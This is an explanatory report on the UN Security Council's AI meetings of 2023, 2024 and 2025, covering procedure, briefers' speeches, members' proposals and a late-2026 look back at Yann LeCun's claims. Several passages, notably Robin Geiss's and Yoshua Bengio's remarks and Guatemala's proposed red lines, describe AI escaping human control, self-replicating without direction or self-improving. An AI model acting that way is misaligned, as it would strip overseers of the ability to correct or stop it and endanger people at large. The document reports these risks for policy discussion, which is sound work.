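# UN Security Council meetings on artificial intelligence in 2024 and 2025

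## How the Security Council came to discuss AI

The United Nations Security Council consists of 15 states and has primary responsibility for international peace and security. The United Kingdom chaired its first formal meeting on artificial intelligence (AI) on 18 July 2023. The United States chaired the second, a briefing on 19 December 2024, and the Republic of Korea chaired the third, an open debate on 24 and 25 September 2025. This count comes from *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a preview by Security Council Report, an independent research organisation that follows the Council. All three meetings took place under a general agenda item, "Maintenance of international peace and security".

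Several smaller meetings took place in between. Over the same period, the General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, produced most of the UN's texts on AI. Much of what governments said in the Council was about which of the two bodies should deal with the technology.

### What the Council can do

Five members of the Security Council are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, all UN members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. Council decisions need nine votes. Any permanent member can veto a substantive decision by voting against it, but the veto does not apply to procedural decisions. A permanent member can therefore block a resolution on a subject but cannot, on its own, keep the Council from meeting about it. Article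 26 makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments, so weapons in general fall within its remit.

The Council can also issue a presidential statement, a text in the Council's name that all its members have agreed to. Members do not vote on it, so any of the 15, including the elected members, can block it. The usual view, for instance in CFR Education's *Boko Haram in Nigeria in 2017 (UNSC)*, a classroom exercise from the Council on Foreign Relations, is that such statements are not legally binding. However, Sievers and Daws (2019), two specialists in Council procedure, point out in *Understanding Notes by the President as “decisions” of the Security Council* that the Charter uses the word "decisions" and never "resolution", and that a decision's validity does not depend on its format. On either view the verbs matter, because a Council that "recognizes" or "takes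 note of" something has not committed to doing anything about it.

The presidency rotates monthly among the members in English alphabetical order, according to the United Nations' *Leadership Positions in the Security Council*. The President chairs the meetings and chooses one or two "signature events" for the month. The other members adopt the programme of work, so they have to accept the choice. But the President's government provides both the subject and the concept note, which sets out the meeting's purpose and the questions the chair wants answered. All three AI meetings were signature events. They are good evidence that the chairing governments thought AI deserved the slot, but much weaker evidence that the whole Council regarded AI as a threat to peace.

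The formats differ mainly in who may speak. The Council's current guide to its working methods, *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024), is dated 13 December 2024, six days before the US-chaired briefing. At a briefing, invited speakers inform the Council, and its members may then make statements. At an open debate, UN members outside the Council may also ask to speak, and the Council may adopt an outcome some time later so that it can reflect what they raised. Both are formal meetings at which the Council can adopt a text. In the guide, the Council also encourages speakers to keep to five minutes, which partly explains why delegates in these records tend to state positions without arguing for them at length.

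Arria-formula meetings are informal and are named after Diego Arria, Venezuela's ambassador. He was Council President in March 1992, when a Croatian priest wanted to tell the Council about the violence in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Arria could find no formal way to hear the priest, so he invited the members to the delegates' lounge. According to Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meetings* (2020), one or more members can call such a meeting without full agreement and can invite anyone they think worth hearing. The meetings usually have no official record or outcome. Members have often used them to prepare a subject for the formal agenda. Switzerland did so with science in 2024, and Korea, Greece and France held one on AI in April 2025, five months before Korea's open debate.

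### The first meeting, July 2023

James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, chaired the Security Council's meeting of 18 July 2023. The official record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), lists three briefers: UN Secretary-General António Guterres; Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic; and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Guterres warned of malicious use by terrorists, criminals and states, of disinformation, and of the interaction between AI and nuclear weapons. Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention, and he wanted governments to conclude negotiations by 2026 on a ban on those that function without human control. He also welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as one of its models. Clark warned that a handful of competing companies were developing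 systems that people could misuse and that nobody fully understood, which he compared to "building engines without understanding the science of combustion". He urged governments to start by learning to test such systems. Zeng said that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term, and suggested that the Council consider a working group on AI. The meeting lasted a little over two hours, and the Council adopted no text. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a forecast from the start of that month, had anticipated no outcome.

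In their replies, members disagreed over whether the Council was the right place to discuss AI. Brazil's ambassador called it premature to treat a mostly civilian technology primarily as a security matter, and thought the General Assembly better suited to a long-term discussion. Ghana wanted the wider UN membership to develop the principles. Russia said the choice of the Council Chamber was "not obvious", held that specialised bodies were already doing the work, and opposed any supranational oversight body for AI. Malta and Switzerland, however, argued that the Council had a responsibility to monitor AI and anticipate the threats it might pose. China's ambassador wanted the UN to coordinate AI governance with all countries taking part, but also suggested that the Council study how AI was being used in conflicts.

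China could claim to have raised the subject early, since it hosted an Arria-formula meeting on emerging technologies in May 2021. The Council then held formal meetings on technology in peacekeeping in August 2021 and on technology and security in May 2022, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

### Smaller steps, December 2023 to October 2024

On 19 December 2023, Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised the next meeting, an Arria-formula meeting on AI and hate speech, disinformation and misinformation. Both countries had raised the matter in July, when the Emirati minister asked for mechanisms to stop AI tools from promoting hatred and Albania's ambassador warned of deepfakes. Like other Arria-formula meetings, it could not lead directly to a Council decision.

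Switzerland, an elected member, treated AI as one branch of science among several. It convened an Arria-formula meeting on 17 May 2024 titled "Unlocking the Potential of Science for Peace and Security", as Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meeting Concept Note* records. In August it invited Council members to Geneva for the 75th anniversary of the 1949 Geneva Conventions. Security Council Report's *Dispatches from the Field* (2024) describes three sessions held one afternoon during the visit on preventing security risks from new technology. As Council President in October, Switzerland called a formal briefing on anticipating the impact of scientific developments on peace and security.

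That briefing took place on 21 October 2024, with the Swiss foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, in the chair. AI was prominent, but the meeting also covered quantum technology and neuroscience. Two of the four briefers, the neurosurgeon Jocelyne Bloch and the neuroscientist Grégoire Courtine, described implants that let paralysed patients walk again, using AI to decode brain signals. Courtine added that their patients could also steer a drone by thought, and that military uses were foreseeable. Amin Awad, president of a Geneva centre on the governance of security forces, spoke about the laws of war. Robin Geiss, director of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, said the most about AI. According to the official record, the UN Security Council's *9753rd meeting* (2024), he warned that humans might lose the ability to constrain artificial general intelligence and that its goals might not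 stay aligned with human values. The term means a future system able to learn and apply knowledge across many fields much as people do.

Geiss also proposed that the Council hold regular "horizon-scanning" dialogues on new science and draw on UN experts through, for example, an annual briefing on the Secretary-General's report on science and technology. Cassis likewise recommended that the Secretary-General inform the Council regularly. China's ambassador said that the conflicts in Gaza and Lebanon had shown the destruction that AI-driven algorithms could cause, and complained of countries that used national security as an excuse to hold back others' technology. According to the UN's summary, *At Security Council Briefing, Experts Voice Concern over Impact of Scientific Developments* (2024), Guyana's representative did not want developing countries to become a "playground" where the makers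 of new weapons tested them.

### What the Council committed itself to

Switzerland had drafted a presidential statement to go with the briefing. Security Council Report (2024) noted that the draft was under a silence procedure over the preceding weekend, meaning it would go through unless a member objected before a deadline. The Council adopted it unanimously later on 21 October, at a separate meeting. The recording of that meeting, the United Nations' *Anticipating the impact of scientific developments on international peace and security* (2024), is two minutes and 15 seconds long.

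The UN Security Council's *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (2024), document S/PRST/2024/6, does not name artificial intelligence. The closest it comes is a paragraph on the "convergence of various scientific fields", which the Council thought might bring an unprecedented acceleration in capabilities within the decade, with possible good and bad effects on peace and security. In nine of the ten paragraphs, the Council reaffirms, acknowledges, recognises, takes note or repeats an earlier call. The only commitment is in the tenth, where the members express their "continued commitment to take into account scientific advances more systematically, where appropriate", in line with the Council's mandate and to the extent that those advances affect international peace and security.

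That committed the Council to little. The members set no date for another meeting, asked for no report, and left out both the regular dialogues that Geiss had proposed and the regular updates that Cassis wanted. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a commitment to consider scientific advances more systematically, "particularly" with regard to their impact on peace and security, but the Council's own text covers only that impact. Still, all 15 members, including Russia, had agreed to it, and governments that wanted the Council to keep working on technology could now quote it.

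### The other UN work that speakers cited

Council delegates constantly referred to texts and forums outside the Council, often citing texts by number alone. The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, 78/265, on 21 March 2024. The United States led the drafting of the resolution, which concerns safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. On 1 July 2024 the Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, which China led, on international cooperation to help countries build their own AI capacity. The United States then helped to found a group of supportive states with Morocco, and China did the same with Zambia.

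Governments adopted the broader Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, the main agreement of a UN summit in New York. In it they decided to create an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. Both ideas came from an advisory body that Guterres had set up in October 2023. The advisory body did not recommend, for the time being, the kind of agency that Guterres had welcomed in July 2023. The Assembly settled the terms of the panel and the dialogue on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years and present an annual report to the Global Dialogue, which meets alternately in Geneva and New York. The resolution came after the US-chaired briefing and a month before the Korean debate, so only speakers at the debate could cite the terms.

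Military AI has its own forums. The Group of Governmental Experts, which states established in 2016, discusses lethal autonomous weapons. It meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons with especially harmful or indiscriminate effects. The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, held outside the UN, cover military uses more widely. The Netherlands and Korea hosted the first summit in The Hague in February 2023, and it produced a joint call to action. The second, in Seoul in September 2024, ended with a "Blueprint for Action" that 63 countries supported, by Korea's count.

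The same two governments then took the subject to the General Assembly. Resolution 79/239 affirms that international law applies to military uses of AI and asks the Secretary-General to report on the opportunities and risks for peace and security, with a focus on matters beyond autonomous weapons. Russia voted against the draft in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 24 December 2024, after the US-chaired briefing on 19 December.

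## The December 2024 briefing chaired by the United States

On 19 December 2024, a month before the Biden administration left office, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the Security Council's second formal meeting on AI. Guterres briefed the Council first, followed by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford University computer scientist who spoke by video link. All 15 members then made statements. Ecuador and Mozambique sent their foreign ministers, Switzerland sent a state secretary, and diplomats spoke for the other eleven. The United Nations press summary, *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*, lists the speakers' ranks, and the UN Security Council's official record, *9821st meeting* (2024), contains their speeches.

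The United States put four questions to the speakers in its concept note, which Security Council Report listed the day before:

- How can the international community ensure that people develop and use AI responsibly?
- How can it govern AI in a way that contributes to peace and narrows digital divides?
- What more can states do to identify and reduce the risks, while avoiding a "patchwork of global governance" that could hamper innovation and deny developing countries the benefits?
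- What more can states do to put safeguards on military uses?

Only the last of the four questions was specifically about military AI, and none was about what the Council itself should do. Speakers could treat the meeting as a general debate on AI, and many did.

### Guterres's warnings and requests

Guterres said AI tools were already helping to identify food shortages, predict displacement and clear landmines in countries in conflict. But he said recent wars had also become testing grounds for military AI, and he considered the erosion of human control over the use of force the most critical problem. Algorithms had "reportedly" already played a part in life-and-death decisions, from intelligence assessments to target selection, he said, without naming the wars or militaries involved.

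He called the integration of AI with nuclear weapons particularly alarming and said states must avoid it at all costs. An AI arms race would make misunderstanding and miscalculation more likely, and AI-enabled cyberattacks could cripple a country's infrastructure. Deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images, video or sound, could set off a diplomatic crisis or unrest. He also warned that data centres' heavy use of energy and water, together with the rush for critical minerals, was creating dangerous competition for resources.

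Guterres called mostly for action outside the Council. He urged governments to move quickly on the promised Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue. He repeated his call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, with new rules by 2026, and said that no country should rely on AI to select or engage targets autonomously. He also backed new ways of financing AI in developing countries, arguing that a world of AI "haves and have-nots" would be permanently unstable. He did not renew the support he gave in July 2023 for a new UN body on AI. He asked the Council's members to "lead by example" and to keep competition over technology from destabilising peace, but he did not suggest a particular decision.

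### LeCun's case for open models

LeCun began by predicting that within a decade everyone would have a virtual staff of AI assistants, available through smart glasses and phones, and that AI would eventually mediate everything people read and watched. He said many governments would find it unacceptable for a handful of companies to control the "digital diet" of their citizens, so the world would need many different assistants, reflecting all its cultures and values.

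LeCun's solution depended on how developers build these systems. They first train a foundation model, a large general-purpose model, on a huge body of material, and then fine-tune it, or train it further for a particular use. If the foundation model is free and open source, anyone may use and modify it, so many groups can fine-tune the same model for their own purposes. His second condition was that data centres around the world train the foundation model together, using cultural material in every language.

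LeCun thought it both desirable and inevitable that open models would dominate. He argued that infrastructure software always ends up open source, as the software for the internet and mobile networks had. He said that users had downloaded Llama, Meta's family of models, 650 million times since mid-2023, and that developers had published 85,000 models derived from it. These figures are good evidence that many developers wanted a free model, but they do not establish that free models would overtake closed ones. Meta, which employed LeCun, also had a direct interest in the argument.

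LeCun accepted that foundation models needed rigorous testing, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. But he said that open-source platforms had historically been more secure than proprietary ones, and that predictions of a flood of AI-generated disinformation had been overblown. He saw "no evidence that current forms of AI present any existential risk", or even a much greater threat than search engines and textbooks. He said the systems of 2024 did not understand the physical world, had no persistent memory, could not "really reason or plan", and learned new skills more slowly than animals do.

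He was nevertheless sure that AI would one day surpass human intellectual abilities. In the official record, he says that "probably over the next decade or two", such superintelligent systems "will do our bidding and remain under our control", which could mean that control would last only 10 or 20 years. In a machine-made transcript from the United Nations, the sentence breaks elsewhere, and the decade or two is the time until such systems arrive. That reading fits better, because he had just said that it would not happen tomorrow. He expected guardrails to shape the systems' behaviour much as laws that could not be broken would shape people's, but did not explain how anyone would build the guardrails.

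LeCun ended by asking for international cooperation to collect cultural material, provide supercomputers in several regions and work out a method for training a free, universal foundation model across them. He also asked governments to unify their regulations so that these would not hinder open-source models, a change that would have suited Meta even without the cooperation he proposed.

### How LeCun's claims had fared by late 2026

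LeCun's remark about reasoning described the systems of 2024 and is badly out of date. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof consists of 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians then confirmed every step with several proof-checkers. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) objects that Alpöge guided the work for months and that the result does not amount to general intelligence, and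 he thinks current AI could not have done it alone. His point about autonomy is fair, but it does little to support the claim that such systems cannot reason.

The evidence on planning is more mixed. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report that the best models had struggled six months earlier to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire, but by October won over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. Epoch also gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models could not yet automate the organisation.

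LeCun has since softened his position somewhat. In 2026 he returned to UN headquarters to speak at its Open Source Week, and Belshaw (2026) published a transcript in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. LeCun said language models were "smart" in coding and mathematics, where a computer can verify the answer, and could "invent new things a little bit". He still called the dangers widely overstated and said AI could not yet deal with the real world, since nobody had a domestic robot. He made a similar argument after the Riemann proof, which Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, saw as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that LeCun replied that an AI that still could not drive was a funny kind of superintelligence.

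His forecast about open models has done better but is only partly right so far. Most of these models are "open-weight", meaning their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. The stricter definition of open source also requires information about the training data, and none of the 16 notable releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) met that condition. On one widely used index of capability, the top four models in September 2026 were closed and the next four were open. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that the best open-weight model, from China, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The lag for the best American open-weight model was 177 days. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months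 behind on cyber*.

LeCun's prediction looks strongest when judged by usage. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, were open-weight. This probably overstates the share of open models, because it leaves out everyone who goes directly to a closed model's maker. Seven of the eight were Chinese, and Meta, which makes Llama, no longer led the field. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) describes how Meta had turned towards closed models before it released the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026. Without that model and one from the American company Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western ones, according to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert,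 2026).

LeCun had left Meta by the time of his 2026 speech. He said that his message to the Council "didn't go very far" and that he had not persuaded Meta's leadership to play a major part in the shared model. He and some colleagues had instead started Project Tapestry, in which participants keep their own data and share only the model parameters learned from it. The project is close to his first request of December 2024, but it began with volunteers, and he was still looking for governments to support it.

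### Li's case for public investment

Li co-directed an institute at Stanford and sat on the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board. In the published text of her speech, *Artificial Intelligence and the Maintenance of International Peace and Security*, Li (2024) notes that she spoke in an individual capacity. Like LeCun, she worried about concentration, saying that a few large companies and a few countries did much of the innovation because training takes so much computing power and data.

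As a remedy, she wanted governments to pay for basic research, education and training, and to treat AI as "a strategic asset to invest in" as well as a technology to regulate. Her model was the National AI Research Resource, a US pilot programme that aims to widen access to computing power and government datasets. She thought other countries needed the same on a global scale, but did not give a cost or say who would pay for countries that could not afford it.

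Li's second proposal was a multilateral AI research institute, a network of research hubs through which countries would pool experts and resources. It would also set global norms for AI "rooted in democratic values". Her written text linked to a Stanford white paper that had already made the case for such an institute. The reference to democratic values poses a difficulty in the Security Council, where China and Russia are permanent members. Li did not say whether the institute would admit only democracies, in which case its norms would hardly be global, or all countries, which would then have to agree on what those values required.

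She also asked for policy based on evidence. Researchers had identified risks such as algorithmic bias, disinformation and the misuse of autonomous systems, but still knew little about their scale, so she proposed a global research agenda. LeCun had also pointed to a lack of evidence, but as a reason for reassurance. He mainly wanted governments to supply infrastructure and keep regulation from impeding open models, while Li wanted them to become major funders of AI and to create an institution that would help set norms.

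Both experts said little about war for a Security Council meeting. LeCun did not mention weapons, and argued that AI would contribute to peace by spreading knowledge and powering economic growth. Li mentioned the misuse of autonomous systems but did not elaborate. She urged the Council "to act with urgency and unity", but the actions she described were for governments and researchers. Neither expert suggested anything comparable to the regular dialogues that Robin Geiss had proposed in October.

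### What the elected members proposed

Several elected members were more specific, although some of their proposals were also for bodies other than the Council. Gabriela Sommerfeld, Ecuador's foreign minister, was interested in an international panel on AI similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. The panel would tell governments what AI could currently do and make evidence-based forecasts. This amounted to support for the already planned Scientific Panel. Sommerfeld also said that geopolitical conflict should not prevent an international regulator from eventually being created for the "physical products that make up artificial intelligence", presumably meaning chips and other hardware. Nobody took up this much bolder idea in the meeting.

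Guyana and Sierra Leone supported a global AI fund for developing countries, which Guterres's advisory body had recommended in its final report that September. Guyana's ambassador argued that small developing states might otherwise miss the benefits of AI altogether, and asked the Council to consider how it could advance such recommendations. Sierra Leone's ambassador wanted the fund to provide technical support as well as money, and said that countries also needed local expertise and the legal institutions to manage the risks. Neither suggested an amount, and the Council does not normally run development funds. Sierra Leone also noted that the African Union's Peace and Security Council had called in June 2024 for a study of what AI would mean for peace and democracy in Africa.

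Switzerland and Slovenia focused on what the Council could do within its existing work. Thomas Gürber, the Swiss state secretary, said that AI could help carry out Council mandates, such as those for peace operations. Switzerland and DiploFoundation, a Geneva-based organisation, had built an AI tool to search and analyse data from ten Council meetings. France, a permanent member, similarly suggested using AI to monitor sanctions.

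Coverage of this meeting is a small warning about relying on such tools unchecked. LeCun holds a New York University professorship named after Jacob T. Schwartz. Digital Watch's *9821st meeting*, an AI-written report, lists Schwartz as an additional participant who "did not speak". That report comes from DiploFoundation, though not necessarily from the same tool. The United Nations press office made much the same mistake about Schwartz by putting a comma after his name.

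Slovenia's ambassador wanted members to raise AI in the Council's discussions of particular countries and themes, as well as in briefings like this one. She said the risks were "not speculative or distant" and cited reports that AI was helping to identify targets in Gaza, particularly in densely populated residential areas, and that many civilians had died or been injured as a result. Her proposal was practical because any member can mention AI when the Council meets on Gaza or another conflict, without needing permission or a new agenda item. Slovenia presented this as a complement to the General Assembly's work, while Russia rejected the Council as a platform for discussing AI at all.

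The Council adopted no text other than its agenda, and Blinken closed the meeting at 11.50 a.m. Ecuador and Switzerland's terms on the Council ended twelve days later, while Guyana, Sierra Leone and Slovenia stayed for another year.

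## The September 2025 open debate chaired by the Republic of Korea

Korea prepared for its debate by holding an informal Arria-formula meeting on AI with Greece and France on 4 April 2025. All three were Council members that year and wanted the Council to deal with the subject. Korea took over the presidency in September, and Kyriakos Mitsotakis, the Greek prime minister, told the Council that month that the open debate built on the April meeting.

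The formal meeting, the Council's 10,005th, began on the afternoon of 24 September 2025, during the week when national leaders gather in New York for the General Assembly. Because of this timing, the speakers were more senior than in December 2024, when no member sent anyone above a foreign minister. President Lee Jae Myung of Korea chaired the meeting, and the presidents of Somalia and Slovenia and the prime minister of Greece spoke.

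### Korea's questions and the speakers

Korea's ambassador, Cha (2025), in *Letter dated 19 September 2025 from the Permanent Representative*, circulated a concept note with four questions:

- How can states use AI to advance peace and security, and how should they guide its development?
- How can the Council help ensure that people apply AI responsibly, for example in peace operations, conflict prevention and early warning?
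- Which risks of misuse are most urgent, and how can the Council address them "through its tools and mandates"?
- How can the Council reinforce other work on AI, inside and outside the UN?

Three of the four questions in Korea's concept note were about the Council's own role, whereas none of those in the US concept note were. This probably helps explain why speakers in 2025 made more proposals for the Council itself. Korea also argued in its note that the Council could draw attention to security risks that fell outside the mandates of other UN bodies.

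Korea called the meeting the Council's first open debate on AI because the meetings of 2023 and 2024 had been briefings. So many governments from outside the Council asked to speak that the debate needed two more sittings.

The debate had 83 speakers over three sittings, according to UN records. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), a machine-made transcript of the first sitting, contains 29: Secretary-General António Guterres, two experts, the 15 Council members and 11 other states. For the second sitting, on 25 September, the speaker list in the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) has 42 names but omits Kenya, whose minister appears in the United Nations transcript, so the correct figure is 43. Another 11 spoke at the last sitting, according to the United Nations list. The speakers included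 61 UN members from outside the Council, the Holy See, the European Union, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the police organisation Interpol. Korea had asked speakers to keep to three minutes, but the three sittings lasted seven hours, or about five minutes per speaker.

The records conflict on when the debate ended, but 26 September is more likely than 25 September. The speaker list dates the last sitting to 25 September. However, the United Nations' *La inteligencia artificial y la paz y la seguridad internacionales* (2025), a Spanish-language page on the same sitting, gives a scheduled start equivalent to 10 a.m. in New York on 26 September, and Türkiye's deputy foreign minister, who spoke first, said the debate was "on its third day".

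### Guterres's four priorities

Guterres opened with many of the warnings he had given in December, about AI-powered targeting, cyberattacks, fabricated video and competition for energy and minerals. He then set out four priorities.

His first was human control over the use of force. He renewed his call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control, and said that as long as nuclear weapons exist, humans must make any decision to use them.

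He also wanted consistent international regulation covering AI systems from design to decommissioning. For military systems this meant legal reviews, human accountability and safeguards against misuse. He had recently sent the General Assembly a report recommending a dedicated process on military AI, open to all states, and he urged governments to take it up.

The third priority was reliable information in conflicts. Guterres asked governments, technology platforms, the media and civil society to work together against AI-generated deception aimed at peace talks, humanitarian access or elections. He said this work should include quickly identifying who had produced and spread a piece of information.

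Finally, he wanted to narrow the gap in AI capacity between countries through training, public infrastructure, more diverse data and fairer access to computing power. In August he had published options to fund this, all of them voluntary. He also said he would soon invite nominations for the new Scientific Panel.

Guterres told the Council and UN members to ensure that military uses of AI complied with international law but, as in December, he did not ask the Council for a particular decision. He recommended a process on military AI that the General Assembly would establish.

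### Bengio's case for verifiable agreements

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, spoke by video link. He chaired the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. The report grew out of a decision by 30 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD.

He began by saying that AI systems had improved faster than even specialists had expected at solving problems and acting on their own. Companies had also started to use AI in AI research, which could speed up progress further. If past trends continued, he said, some systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks "in as little as five years, maybe 10 years", which would be between 2030 and 2035.

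This was an extrapolation, and Bengio said that nobody knew how fast AI would advance. The trend has since continued, with progress in mathematics and planning by late 2026, although Epoch AI found that the best models still could not take over its work. These results do not measure performance across most cognitive tasks, but they make the near end of his range look more plausible than the far end.

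His next step was that safety had not kept up. Scientists still did not know how to design AI that would reliably follow instructions, avoid harming people and respect human rights. More capable systems would therefore bring larger dangers, and he took three from the International AI Safety Report:

- **Concentrated power.** Systems as capable as humans could give a few companies, countries or individuals a decisive economic, political or military advantage.
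- **Malicious use.** AI could make it easier to develop chemical and biological weapons, mount cyberattacks and design persuasive disinformation.
- **Loss of control.** If capabilities passed the human level without scientific guarantees of safety, AI could come to operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control".

Bengio argued that governments should plan for the last outcome even if its probability was small, because it would put all of humanity at risk. He did not say how likely it was. His argument does not depend on his timetable, although a shorter timetable leaves less time to prepare.

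Bengio wanted much more research on safe AI, including projects like LawZero, a non-profit he had recently founded. LawZero was trying to build an AI that would be safe by design and could check whether other systems were following their instructions. But he thought technical safety would not be enough if states competed to build the most powerful systems. Governments that slow down or accept limits need a way to check that their rivals are doing the same, since they may not trust each other. He compared this with nuclear arms control and said researchers were working on software and hardware methods of verification.

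The nuclear comparison shows why inspection is needed more clearly than how it would work for AI. Nuclear inspectors can look for missiles and for material that is hard to make, whereas a trained AI model is a file that its owner can copy, and the chips that run it are also used for ordinary computing. Bengio referred delegates to a brief by the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, but did not describe a working system.

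Bengio also backed international "red lines", meaning limits that no developer or government should cross. Earlier that week he had joined about 200 others, among them former heads of state and Nobel laureates, in calling for them. He did not list any in his speech, but the next day Guatemala's foreign minister gave as examples AI that repeatedly improves itself, AI that copies itself without human direction, and AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. The minister suggested that the Council itself consider setting such limits. The limit on self-improvement would be particularly hard to define. Bengio said companies were already using AI to develop AI, so negotiators would have to decide how much human involvement makes that acceptable.

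### Choi's alternative to scaling

Yejin Choi, a Stanford University computer scientist who grew up in South Korea, was more concerned with who could build AI than with how powerful it might become. She said the field had put most of its money and effort into scaling, which means training ever larger systems on more data with more computing power. She accepted that the results were impressive, but said the cost had left the most advanced models in the hands of a few companies in a few countries, which limited who could try other ideas.

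As the first part of her alternative, Choi wanted researchers to design smaller AI systems that learn from far less data, adapt through interaction and recognise what they do not know. She said children gain common sense by observing the world, without reading endless internet text. If AI could learn in a similar way, many more universities and governments could afford to work on it.

Choi also wanted AI to serve speakers of all languages. Leading models performed worse in many languages other than English and reflected narrow cultural assumptions. She thought developers would have to change the training data, the goals a system learns to pursue and the tests that measure its success, because patching a finished model would not fix these problems.

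To get there, she asked governments and international bodies to fund risky research that companies neglect because it may not pay off soon, and to pay for fellowships, training and joint institutes. She also asked them to build shared public infrastructure, including open datasets in many languages, tests of how well systems handle different cultures, and computing power for countries and universities that lack it. Fei-Fei Li, also of Stanford, had made a similar case for public investment in December 2024. Choi added the scientific argument that a field relying on one expensive method may miss better ones.

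She presented the smaller systems as a research goal and did not claim that they could already match the largest models. She also did not estimate the cost of the infrastructure. If small systems never caught up, they would not open up the frontier of the field as she hoped, but her argument for public funding would hold, because better datasets and more access to computing power would be useful anyway.

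Bengio and Choi agreed that too few companies and countries controlled AI, and both wanted more public research, but their remedies could conflict. Bengio wanted governments to see and control what the most advanced developers were doing, which is easier when there are few of them. Choi wanted many more people to be able to build advanced systems. If her cheaper methods worked very well, small groups could build powerful AI without large data centres, which would make malicious use harder to prevent and agreements harder to verify. The two aims are compatible if widely available systems stay well below the level that worried Bengio, but neither expert said where that level was.

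### Lee's "silicon curtain"

Lee cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who had compared the technology to a cute tiger cub. Lee said the cub might grow up to devour its owners or become a beloved companion. His main political argument was about inequality. He warned that an extreme technological divide could become a "silicon curtain" worse than the Iron Curtain of the Cold War.

He did not think that countries could stop the technology or would stop competing over it. He thought the only realistic course was to compete for national interests while cooperating on common rules. He asked the Council to reassess the security landscape and look for new collective responses, which he left others to suggest. He also mentioned that AI could help monitor the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

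Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa had 18% of the world's population but only 1% of its capacity to store and process data, and that the continent refused to be a "lab rat" for new military technology. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism". On 25 September the foreign minister of Belarus accused the West of deliberately building a silicon curtain to gain a military advantage. Lee had said one might emerge if countries failed to prepare.

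### What governments proposed

Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, asked for regular briefings by the Secretary-General on AI developments that affect peace and security. Robin Geiss and the Swiss foreign minister had made a similar suggestion in October 2024, but the Council left it out of its statement. The proposal was still among the easiest to carry out. Any President of the Council could invite the Secretary-General once, as the United States and Korea had done, but regular briefings would need wider support. Pirc Musar also wanted the Council to discuss AI when it dealt with the protection of civilians, humanitarian aid and peace operations.

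Guyana's foreign minister, Hugh Todd, focused on the Council's own decisions. He said that parties to conflicts were using AI to evade sanctions and make ceasefires less likely, although he gave no cases. He wanted the Council to use AI to detect sanctions evasion, track ceasefire violations and counter disinformation. He also wanted peacekeeping mandates to include rules for the use of AI and training for peacekeepers. Denmark also argued for monitoring and described software that would combine data from satellites, drones and sensors and alert UN staff when troops or artillery moved. These proposals fit work that the Council already does. They are easier to accept because they would not limit anyone's military AI, but for the same reason they do not address the main danger.

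Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Timothy Kabba, pointed out that nobody had good data on how widely AI was already used in conflicts or what effect it had. He called for a worldwide mapping and risk assessment of AI in military and security work, which governments could use to decide on rules. Speakers in the debate illustrated the gap in data by making serious claims about particular wars with little shared evidence. Kabba did not say who would do the mapping, or why armed forces would reveal what they had.

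Panama's foreign minister, Javier Martínez-Acha, said that private development of AI could not continue to escape public scrutiny, and that the Council should promote international standards and independent audits of AI systems. The foreign minister of the Maldives also asked for audits of high-risk systems, and for "battlefield black boxes" to check whether armies were obeying the laws of war. Like the black box in an aircraft, such a device could help investigators by recording what a weapon had detected and who had approved the attack. Neither minister explained who would appoint the auditors or have access to the recordings.

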